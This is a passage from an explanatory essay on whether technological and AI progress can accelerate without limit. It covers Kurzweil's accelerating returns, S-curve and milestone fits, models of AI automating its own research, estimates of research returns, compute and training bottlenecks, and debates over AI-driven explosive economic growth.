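Readers and reviewers can also become the bottleneck. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before journals publish them, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took nearly eight years. The second took only about two, partly because of AI tools. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

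On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month while it improves its moderation. The blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get around the limit by having different co-authors submit. With AI tools, people can produce papers faster than others can check them. A shortage of checkers may delay the use of new results without slowing their production, though better software could ease the shortage.

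### Can a series of S-curves make an exponential?

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil accepts that every technology levels off, but argues that a new one then takes over. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) divides the history of computing into five "paradigms": electromechanical calculators like those used in the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last. Kurzweil compared 49 machines and found that the computing speed $1,000 bought doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

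He attributes this to two kinds of feedback. Engineers use the best tools of one stage to build the next, and success attracts more money. His "law of accelerating returns" is the claim that technologies in general follow this pattern, so that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

Whether successive S-curves add up to an exponential depends on how much each new technology improves on the last and how long that takes. The table shows four possibilities.

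| Gain from each new technology | Time each one takes | Combined curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold every time | 10 years every time | Exponential, doubling about every 3 years |
| 10-fold every time | 10 years, then 5, 2.5 and so on | Infinite by year 20 |
| 10-fold every time | 10 years, then 20, 40 and so on | Percentage growth falls, with no ceiling |
| 10-fold, then 3.2-fold, 1.8-fold and so on | 10 years every time | Levels off at 100 times the starting value |

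One technology replacing another therefore doesn't guarantee that a third will follow. Aircraft moved from propellers to jets, but no further generation has followed to break the record. Computing has had a much longer run of successful replacements, which is good evidence about computing but weaker evidence about other fields.

### Chips in 2025 and 2026

Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and a sixth paradigm, probably three-dimensional circuits, to take its place. Instead, progress slowed gradually, and chipmakers found several workarounds. Intel's 2012 Poulson processor had 3.1 billion transistors. Apple's 2025 M3 Ultra has 184 billion on two joined pieces of silicon. The transistor count doubled about every 2.2 years if both pieces are counted, and every 2.7 years if only one is.

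Fitting transistors closer together has become much harder. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began mass production of its "2-nanometre" generation in late 2025. It advertises about 15% more transistors per unit area than the previous generation, which came out about two years earlier. Doubling every two years would have required 100% more. Chipmakers have made up much of the difference by making chips larger and joining several pieces of silicon together.

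Computing speed per dollar, Kurzweil's preferred measure, kept growing but stopped accelerating. His formula gives about 2.5 billion calculations a second for $1,000 in 2000 and 5 × 10^16 in 2025, an average doubling time of about one year. Nvidia's best consumer graphics card of 2025 had a list price of $2,000, or about $1,100 in 2001 money. By Nvidia's figures, it does about 10^14 calculations a second at standard precision and about 3 × 10^15 at the very low precision that is enough to run some AI models. Starting from Kurzweil's value for 2000, that is a doubling every 1.6 years at standard precision or every 1.2 years at low precision. Even at low precision, the card has about a seventh of the speed that he equated with a human brain and expected $1,000 to buy by about 2023.

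Computing therefore kept growing roughly exponentially, as a series of S-curves can, but its doubling times did not shrink as Kurzweil's law requires. Bloom's findings suggest that even this exponential growth depends on a growing research effort. In Kurzweil's model, spending on computing grows exponentially. If spending levelled off, the model would give only ordinary exponential growth, and falling research productivity would then reduce the growth rate further.

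### Why growing cities need faster innovation

Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues reached a more worrying version of the same idea in *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities* (2007). They found that a city's wages, patents and similar outputs rise faster than its population N. Many are proportional to N^β, where β is about 1.15 or more, so a city with twice as many people has about 2.2 times the output or more.

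In their model, a city spends part of its output on upkeep and uses the rest to grow:

dN/dt = aN^β − cN

Here a sets the pace of growth and c sets how much upkeep the city needs. Because β is above 1, a city whose output exceeds its upkeep grows hyperbolically, towards infinite size at a definite date. Before then it would run out of resources and collapse, unless a major innovation changed the conditions and began a new cycle of growth.

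Each restart begins with a larger city, which has less time before its next singularity. If upkeep is small compared with output, that time is proportional to N^(1−β). If β is 1.15, a city ten times as large has about 30% less time to find its next innovation. A city would therefore need innovations at ever shorter intervals to keep growing forever, as in the second row of the table above.

This describes what continued growth would require but gives no reason to think inventors will manage it. The equation also leaves out how world population stopped growing hyperbolically, which happened through falling birth rates and without a collapse.

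### One S-curve for all of history?

The physicist Theodore Modis accepts that small S-curves follow one another, but argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that they fit inside a larger S-curve that must also level off. His main evidence is a list of 27 milestones in the history of the universe. According to *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, he combined the views of thirteen sources, including himself. The list starts with the first stars, 10 billion years ago, and includes the origin of life, agriculture and the Industrial Revolution. The last entry is the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dates to 1995.

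Modis measures the rate of change by the spacing between historical milestones. When he fitted a logistic curve, the rate peaked around 1990, which would put history just past the midpoint of its S-curve. Modis checked the forecast in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* after twenty years. An exponential trend would have brought new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none. The logistic curve put the next one around 2033.

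He also found that a logistic curve fits US output about three times better than an exponential, with growth slowing from 2013 onwards. But the percentage growth rate can fall even if output has no ceiling, as it would under the linear productivity growth that Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon describe.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted a hyperbola to the same milestones. His equation gives the number of milestones per year as 2.054/(2029 − t), where t is the calendar year, and accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the data. The rate becomes infinite in 2029, but Korotayev interprets that date as a turning point after which change begins to slow. Two researchers who both expect a slowdown therefore found turning points almost forty years apart in the same list of milestones.

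Critics say that such lists are subjective, because the compiler decides what counts as a milestone. That choice alone can produce a close fit. Korotayev's equation implies that the gap to the next milestone is always about half the time left until 2029. Anyone who picks an event from 10,000 years ago, then one from 5,000, 2,500 and so on will get the same kind of hyperbola, with its singularity near the time of writing. This spacing comes naturally to people who know more about recent events than distant ones. Kurzweil's "Canonical Milestones" chart, a companion to his better-known "Countdown to Singularity", has the same problem because it uses Modis's list.

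Korotayev's partial answer is that Alexander Panov independently compiled a similar list from different sources. The two lists differ a good deal but show much the same acceleration, so one author's taste cannot explain it. Still, both men were looking back from around 2000 and could have shared a bias towards recent events. Modis's judgement that milestones are missing is no more objective. Someone who counted the smartphone, gene editing and AI systems that prove new theorems could fill the gaps and conclude that change is still accelerating.

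### The date and height of the ceiling

The general argument shows that growth must eventually slow, but not when or at what level. Modis tried to estimate the ceiling from the shape of the curve. When an S-curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is already 15% above the S-curve. If a trend still looks exponential, its ceiling should therefore be at least seven times the present level.

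That gives a minimum for the ceiling. To estimate a maximum, Modis assumed that a trend cannot seriously affect society until it reaches about 10% of its ceiling. From this and a few historical cases, he concluded that the ceiling is at most about 14 times the level at which the trend begins to matter.

Chips are a counterexample. Intel's 486 processor, common in office computers in the early 1990s, had 1.2 million transistors. One half of an M3 Ultra has 92 billion, more than 75,000 times as many. That also exceeds Modis's forecast that the number of transistors would rise at most eightfold from its level in about 2012, to roughly 25 billion.

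To predict when a trend will end, Alexander recommends understanding what drives it. Epidemiologists can predict when an epidemic will slow if they know how fast it spreads and how many people are still susceptible. Without such knowledge, he suggests assuming that we are seeing the trend at a random point in its life, which gives it an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has.

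If rapid scaling of AI began in 2019, as many people say, it had lasted seven years when Alexander wrote. It would then have a 7/(7 + 2), or 78%, chance of lasting at least two more years. This estimate is only a starting point for someone who knows nothing else, and Alexander doubts that the distribution behind it has a clear meaning for AI.

None of the limits described here has any particular connection to human ability. Aircraft speeds leveled off at about nine times the speed of a diving peregrine falcon. Kurzweil estimated that each connection in the brain makes about 200 calculations a second and that the electronics of 2001 were ten million times faster. He did not expect physical limits on intelligence to matter for a couple of centuries. Speed alone does not make a machine intelligent, but these figures give no reason to expect machines to stop improving at the human level.

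A high ceiling also does little to delay growth to levels below it. In the earlier table of three curves, the logistic curve has a ceiling of 100 and passes 50 only about a year after the exponential. With a ceiling of 1,000, it would pass 50 less than four weeks after the exponential.

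## Could AI that improves AI make progress accelerate without limit?

The known limits allow far more progress than has happened so far, and AI could make that progress quickly if it sped up its own development. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines could design even better ones, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement, and they include cases where AI does only part of the work.

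Good thought it more likely than not that people would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but he didn't say how fast the explosion would be. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed a pace, in a model that Ord presents as a toy case. Computing speed had been doubling about every two years. Suppose AI systems take over the research behind that trend and run on the computers they improve. After the first doubling, which takes two years, they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the next three months. These times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, so computing speed passes every finite level before the fourth year ends.

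Chip research has needed more and more people and money to keep up its pace, and new factories take years to build. Most recent work therefore focuses on software, because a company can run a better AI system almost immediately on the chips it already has. The question is whether software could keep speeding up its own improvement with a fixed number of chips.

### From research effort to a growth rate

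The standard model uses the same rule for ideas that economists apply to technology in general. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a given set of chips can do, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here δ scales the rate of progress, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is normally below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δL^λ A^(−β). With a fixed number of human researchers, this rate falls as A rises.

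Now suppose AI does all the research. Labour equals computing power C multiplied by efficiency, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers:

L = CA

This workforce could be very large. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate OpenAI's capacity at about 10 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, a day. An AI system generates about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that take a person up to a working day. At that rate, OpenAI's capacity could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems.

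Putting CA in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The percentage growth rate is now δC^λ A^(λ−β). Each doubling of efficiency multiplies this rate by 2^λ, because there are twice as many AI researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. If λ is larger than β, growth accelerates hyperbolically. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If β is larger, growth slows even though AI does all the research.

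Economists usually state the condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. Growth accelerates if r is above 1. (Ord uses r for a different quantity, the exponent of A, which is 1 + λ − β here, but both pass 1 at the same point.) The ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is 1.39, efficiency rises 2.6-fold, so the AI workforce grows by more than the next doubling of research requires. If r is 0.8, efficiency rises only 1.7-fold, and the workforce grows by less than the next doubling requires.

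### Estimates of r

Nobody has measured r in a fully automated laboratory, so researchers infer it by comparing past improvements in software with the growth of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the most recent estimate. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, while software efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these figures gives an r of 1.07, barely enough for acceleration.

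Other estimates use different kinds of software. Erdil and colleagues (2024) studied chess programs, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites their work but calls the evidence inconclusive. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compares progress with research effort in several domains. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses computer vision. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives separate estimates for three branches of AI research, two of which are in the table.

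| Estimate | Software | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | AI models, mainly the computing needed to run them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several domains | – | 1–4 |

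Most central estimates are above 1, the threshold above which progress would become explosive instead of slowing down, but nearly every range extends to 1 or below.

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results to get the λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01 that Li and colleagues later used. With these values, each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

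The λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, since it implies that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the pace would take about 23 months to rise tenfold. The estimate may be too high because computing power grew along with the research workforce, and some gains attributed to researchers came from more chips. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make r look too high. Other problems could make r look too low. For example, most estimates leave out improvements that companies make to a model after its initial training. Ho and Whitfill themselves consider the data and assumptions shakier than most people realise, and call for experiments.

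The standard equation also treats researchers as interchangeable, so enough first-year students could match the most gifted scientist. Tadepalli finds this implausible and distinguishes efficiency (how much work a chip does on tasks AI can already perform) from capability (the share of research tasks AI can perform). If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same AI workforce has to cover more tasks. An explosion therefore needs both to improve fast enough.

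Tadepalli estimates capability from the time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Each doubling lets AI take over roughly 60% of the research work that still needs people. The resulting return is 3.45, well above the required 1, though the range is 0.60 to 8.22. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of draws. The model leaves out the computing needed for training and experiments, and the ranges are themselves judgements, so 49% is not the probability of an explosion. A firmer result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

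### Software, chips and the wider economy

AI could also speed up its own development by helping to design better chips and by making the economy more productive, so that it could afford more of them. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, summarises a model of these feedback loops from their 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. In the model, growth becomes explosive if each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. Several loops can achieve this together even if none is strong enough alone.

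Explosive growth would take surprisingly little automation. If AI took over the same share of tasks in every sector, including research, a share of 8% would double the long-run growth rate, and 13% would be enough to make growth explosive. Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods.

Bloom's figures suggest high returns to chip research, even though sustaining Moore's law now takes many more researchers. The earlier estimate from those figures, that research productivity falls by about 0.2% for each 1% gain in transistors, corresponds to a β of 0.2. If λ is 1, r is about 5, much higher than any central estimate for software.

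The low threshold depends on the assumption that plentiful AI work in some tasks can always make up for scarce human work in others. Davidson and colleagues think bottlenecks are important, because they make each additional AI worker add less, and growth then trails off unless AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. Even without bottlenecks, an economy just past the threshold might take decades to reach the singularity. But in one illustrative calculation that ignores bottlenecks, full automation of software research and a little automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. The 13% figure illustrates how loops can reinforce each other, but it is a poor guide to when growth would take off.

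### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

These models treat improvement as smooth and continuous. Ord shows that this assumption, together with the usual choice of equation, makes singularities look easier to reach than they are.

With the usual equation, superexponential growth always leads to a singularity. Ord's counterexample is the equation for a double exponential:

dA/dt = A log A

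The percentage growth rate is log A, which rises by the same amount with each doubling of A, whereas in a hyperbola each doubling multiplies the growth rate by a constant factor. Starting from A = 2, the second doubling takes 58% as long as the first, the third 42% and the fourth 32%. Doublings keep getting shorter, but the total time they take grows without limit, so A is finite at every date. Ten doublings take about 3.5 times as long as the first, a thousand take 10 times as long and a million take 20 times as long.

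Ord suggests that this equation could describe AI research if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's output rose with the logarithm of that number, because they learned a little from one another. Kurzweil preferred the same equation in 2003 because it avoids infinity. As long as improvement is continuous, though, the equation is a special case that would no longer hold if returns were slightly stronger or weaker.

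Growth without a singularity becomes the normal case once we account for the time each round of improvement takes. People or AI systems have to design a better system, build it and put it to work before it can contribute to the next one. If every round takes a year, only ten rounds fit into ten years, and each makes a finite improvement. If A starts at 10 and every round squares it, A reaches 10^1,024 after ten years, which is enormous but still finite.

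To get a singularity, infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite period. Let T_n be the generation time of round n and ΔA_n the improvement it brings. Ord proves that a singularity occurs if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many steps.
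- The improvements ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to more than any finite amount.

Easily meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. Suppose the rounds take 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on. Their total time has no limit, so there is no singularity even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. If the rounds shorten slightly faster, in proportion to 1/n^1.01, their total time is finite, and a singularity occurs even if round n adds only 1/n to A.

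The roboticist Hans Moravec had found the same threshold while refining Solomonoff's example. If the nth generation of computers is n² times as fast as the first, its successor takes 1/n² as long to develop, and the total time for all generations is finite. If it is only n times as fast, the total time grows without limit. Solomonoff's example easily meets the condition for a finite total, because each generation takes half as long as the one before.

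A company that now trains a new model every few months would eventually have to finish a generation in a second, then a millisecond, then a microsecond to meet Ord's condition. Some improvement loops already take only seconds, such as when an AI system rewrites its scaffold, the ordinary software that connects it to tools. But a better way to train a new model takes months to develop, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Ord expects the quick loops to run out of improvements if the slow ones don't advance, so he thinks generation times will stop shrinking well above zero.

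Growth could still be extreme. In an example from Li and colleagues, r is 1.39 and each improvement always takes three months to start helping with research. In the long run, the logarithm of A then doubles about every 6.4 months. If A had doubled 10 times by one date, it would have doubled about 20 times by 6.4 months later and about 40 times after another 6.4 months.

### Acceleration that ends in a steady regime

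If each generation of AI takes at least some minimum time to produce, progress follows the path Ord sketches. It starts as exponential growth at human speed, goes through a period of acceleration, becomes a much faster exponential at machine speed, and finally plateaus. Solomonoff's example shows the middle of this path if we add a rule that no round can take less than a month.

The first five rounds still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and computing speed rises 32-fold in just under four years. The sixth round would have taken three weeks but now takes a month, as does every later round. At the four-year mark, when Solomonoff's formula gives infinity, speed is 64 times its starting level. Growth is exponential from then on, and speed doubles every month, or rises about 4,100-fold a year. A ceiling at a million times the starting level would force growth to flatten within about 14 months.

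Most of the improvement in this example comes after the acceleration ends. The accelerating period brings a 32-fold gain, and the steady period brings a gain of more than 30,000-fold before the ceiling is reached. So technological change can accelerate and then settle into a stable growth rate, and the stable period may be more disruptive. The important factors are the shortest generation time that AI research can reach and how much room for improvement is left at that point.

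A minimum generation time leads to a stable growth rate only if each round also brings the same percentage gain, which Ord finds quite plausible. In the example by Li and colleagues, the delay is fixed but the gains keep getting larger, so growth stays superexponential until something else limits it. If ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, the gains shrink and growth slows.

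### Thorstad's case for doubt

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that nobody has justified the strong growth assumptions behind the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become many times more intelligent than people. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months and has risen a thousandfold by 17.9 months. About three days later, the formula reaches infinity. Thorstad grants that AI may come close to human intelligence, but he argues that expecting it to go so far beyond that level requires exceptionally good evidence. He also gives several reasons to expect growth to slow.

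One reason is that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problem, so handing the research to AI would not remove it. The standard model already accounts for this through β, and its result depends on whether the AI workforce would grow fast enough to compensate. Drug research shows that β can be large, but estimates for AI software fall both above and below the threshold for acceleration.

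Another reason is that a single slow step can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instant and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times as fast. A defender of the explosion can reply that AI may also take over part of the remaining tenth. If it automates half, the maximum speedup rises to 20 times. Tadepalli's high estimate for capability suggests that AI is taking over research tasks quickly enough for an explosion, but that estimate assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it.

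Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the things that produce it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and several other fields, exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in performance. Part of this contrast comes from the scales, since chess ratings, as Ord points out, are logarithmic. In any case, the standard model requires only more research from the same chips, not a measure of intelligence, which is why Ord says it describes a "labour explosion". This makes the model easier to test but leaves open how intelligent the systems would become.

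Thorstad shows that some philosophical arguments for the explosion are weak. David Chalmers claimed that more intelligent systems will always be at least proportionally better at designing intelligent systems. His main example was that Alan Turing could design a computer and an average person could not. Thorstad replies that this single case comes from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, and cannot show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. Ord's mathematics supports him. Whether a singularity occurs depends on the whole curve, so returns measured over part of it can neither establish one nor rule it out.

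Thorstad's case is strong against growth without limit, and Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1 because of physical and computational limits. His case is much weaker against a large but finite acceleration, which most recent models are meant to describe. Thorstad himself allows that harder ideas may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, nine doublings of software efficiency were enough to raise the pace tenfold.

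### Experiments need chips, and training takes months

Researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to run AI systems. If the supply of chips is fixed, a larger AI workforce may have to queue for them. Tom Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* illustrates the problem with a standard economic formula. With equal weight on labour and computing, it is:

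R = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is research output, L is labour and K is the computing available for experiments, all set to 1 today. When ρ is negative, a shortage of either input limits research output. If ρ is −0.2 and K stays at 1, R cannot exceed (½)^(−5), or 32, however large L becomes. Davidson puts this limit at about 30. An unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would therefore make software progress about 30 times as fast at first, but progress would then slow as ideas got harder to find.

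A commenter objected that the ratio of researchers to chips has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson found this a compelling objection to the simple formula, but a weaker one if progress depends on the number of experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs. That number has changed much less, because the biggest runs have grown along with the supply of chips.

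Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing power. Their estimates range from very easily to not at all, depending on what kind of experiment counts. Chan and colleagues interpret the result to mean that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can already learn something about large models from very small ones, but nobody knows whether such shortcuts will keep working. The supply of chips can also grow. Davidson and colleagues report that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, though sustaining that pace takes investment and factories as well as good software.

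Data could also be a constraint. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly to sustain even the present pace after 2028. A lack of data is less of a risk for AI research than for most fields, because an AI system can change a program, run it and learn from the result, whereas in biology it may have to wait for cells to grow.

Training time limits the loop more directly, since a leading model can take three months or more to train. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have made training more efficient and could keep shortening it. A tenfold gain in efficiency would let a company train the same model in 9 days instead of 90, but if it uses the whole gain to shorten training, the new model is no more capable than the old one. Companies can also improve an existing model without starting again, but Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on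 how far that can go. Ord expects training times to fall and then reach a floor, which would rule out a singularity but still allow very fast exponential growth.

It is unclear whether any of these bottlenecks would prevent a large acceleration. Genewein and colleagues say that nobody knows when such frictions will begin to slow automated AI research. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20% that the next few years would include a two-year period with as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records, put the probability at 8%, rising to 18% if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects.

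That would be only a threefold speed-up, and even a larger one need not involve an explosion. Suppose AI made research ten times as fast as people would have managed alone, and that multiple never rose further. If capability would have followed the curve A(t) with human researchers alone, it would now follow A(10t), which has the same shape but reaches each level in a tenth of the time. Ord argues that this would create many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion, because safety researchers, companies and governments would have far less time to understand each new system before the next one arrived.

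## Would accelerating AI make the whole economy accelerate?

Faster progress in AI need not make the whole economy grow faster. Software, where AI could most easily speed up its own development, makes up only about 2% of US output. The rest includes food, housing, transport and care. Computing is one precedent. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet US income per person kept growing by about 2% a year.

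Some researchers still think AI could cause explosive growth, which Davidson defines as world output growing more than 30% a year. At that rate output would double every 2.6 years, while its most recent doubling took 19 years. They argue that AI able to do nearly any job would differ from all earlier machines because it would replace human labor, the one input that nobody can manufacture.

### If companies could build workers

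Economists describe how inputs become output with a production function. A common one is:

Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is capital (machines and buildings) and L is labour. The exponents roughly match the shares of income that go to capital and labour. They add up to 1, so doubling both capital and labour doubles output, as adding a second factory with the same equipment and staff would. By Bloom's figures for the US economy, doubling all the research done so far improves technology by about 25%.

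Suppose that K and L both start at 100 and A at 1, so output is also 100.

| What doubles | Output |
|---|---|
| Machines | 132 |
| Machines and total research | 165 |
| Machines and workers | 200 |
| Machines, workers and total research | 250 |

Today companies can double their machines but not the population. Doubling only the machines raises output by 65% at most. Investment comes out of output, so it grows more slowly than the stock of machines, and economic growth slows.

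AI workers would consist of chips, software and electricity, which money can buy. Everything in the last row could then double, and output would rise 2.5-fold. If society kept investing the same share of output, investment would also rise 2.5-fold, while the stock of machines and AI workers would only have doubled. That stock would then grow 25% faster than before, and its next doubling would come sooner. Economists call it increasing returns to scale when doubling all inputs more than doubles output, and here it produces hyperbolic growth.

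Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) show in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that the result holds under weaker assumptions. With Bloom's figures, growth accelerates if doubling the machines and AI workers raises output by more than about 60%. As in Roodman's model, output funds more machines and AI workers as well as research.

In another of their models, technology never improves, and growth is fast simply because AI workers are cheap. Output grows by more than 30% a year if:

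c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

Here c is the cost of an AI system that does one person's work, and s is the share of output that society saves and invests. Erdil and Besiroglu put c at about $15,000, based on the price of AI chips and an estimate of how much computing the human brain does. A saving rate of 20%, typical of Western countries, would then be enough. If an AI worker cost $50,000, the economy would have to save about 46%. The $15,000 figure assumes software as efficient as the brain, and the model leaves out land, energy and raw materials, so the model is more useful for showing how sensitive growth is to the cost of AI workers than for predicting a growth rate.

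Erdil and Besiroglu think widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century is about as likely as not. They report that Davidson tentatively gave explosive growth a 30% chance if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Davidson also found stagnation highly plausible, because slower population growth should mean slower growth in the number of researchers. He cites a survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by an average of less than 5% a year until 2100. The survey left out the longer history of acceleration and had no questions about advanced AI.

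### If half of all tasks became free

The case for explosive growth depends on AI being able to do nearly everything. If it cannot, the remaining tasks, which economists call weak links, may limit output.

Suppose an economy needs equal amounts of office work, X, and physical work, Z, and produces:

Y = 2 / (1/X + 1/Z)

With X and Z at 100, output is 100. If AI doubles the amount of office work, output rises to 133. Ten times as much office work raises it to 182. Even an infinite amount, which makes half of all tasks free, only raises output to 200.

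How much output rises depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive a general formula. If tasks that account for a share s of all costs become free, output is multiplied by:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The example uses σ = ½, but Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3. At that value, making half of all tasks free raises output by only 35%. They take cognitive work to be a third of the economy, and making all of it free raises output by less than a fifth. These results depend heavily on σ, since the gain is infinite if σ is 1 or more.

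The formula leaves out what the displaced office workers do next. If people did all the work at the start and the office workers could all retrain for physical work, Z would double to 200 and output would double again to 400. The exponent in the formula would then become 1/(1 − σ). Output would be four times its starting level, but this gain would happen only once, so its effect on the growth rate depends on how long the change takes. It would add about 15% a year over ten years, but only 1.4% a year over a century.

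### A century of automation without acceleration

Machines have taken over tasks for more than a century without raising the growth rate. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones offered an explanation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). The economist Matt Clancy simplifies it in *The Great Inflection*, his debate with Tamay Besiroglu in the magazine *Asterisk*.

In Clancy's version, inventing new technology requires many tasks, and inventors cannot skip any of them. Ideas get harder to find, so each task takes 1% more working hours every year. Meanwhile, machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, which frees people to work on the rest. The two effects cancel out, so the economy keeps growing at 2%. Without automation, growth would slow. Growth would become explosive only if machines took over tasks much faster or took over all of them.

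Jones and Tonetti used US data to test how much weak links matter. They estimate that at least 87% of the growth in business productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Better machines alone added little because the tasks still done by people limited output.

Jones and Tonetti then simulated two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been without the acceleration. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If some do, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year in both simulations, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume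 people get better at their work.

In May 2026, Jones presented a newer version of the fast case in which growth reaches 13%. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), dates that to 2040 and still considers it too slow. The blogger expects general-purpose robots to match a typical worker by about 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040. In that case human labour would no longer be the weak link, though energy might be. The blogger also notes that the data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

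The measurements are also weak because they rely on ChatGPT's research tool to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over in each period, a step Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". In the business sector, they find that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same kinds of task. If the tool's estimates doubled the true pace of automation, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The simulated dates depend on these estimates, though the weak-links argument does not.

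### Where Clancy and Besiroglu part

In a 2023 debate, Clancy and Besiroglu considered whether economic growth would be at least ten times as fast as in the past century, for a decade or more, if AI could do most or all human tasks. Besiroglu put the chance at 65%, and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%.

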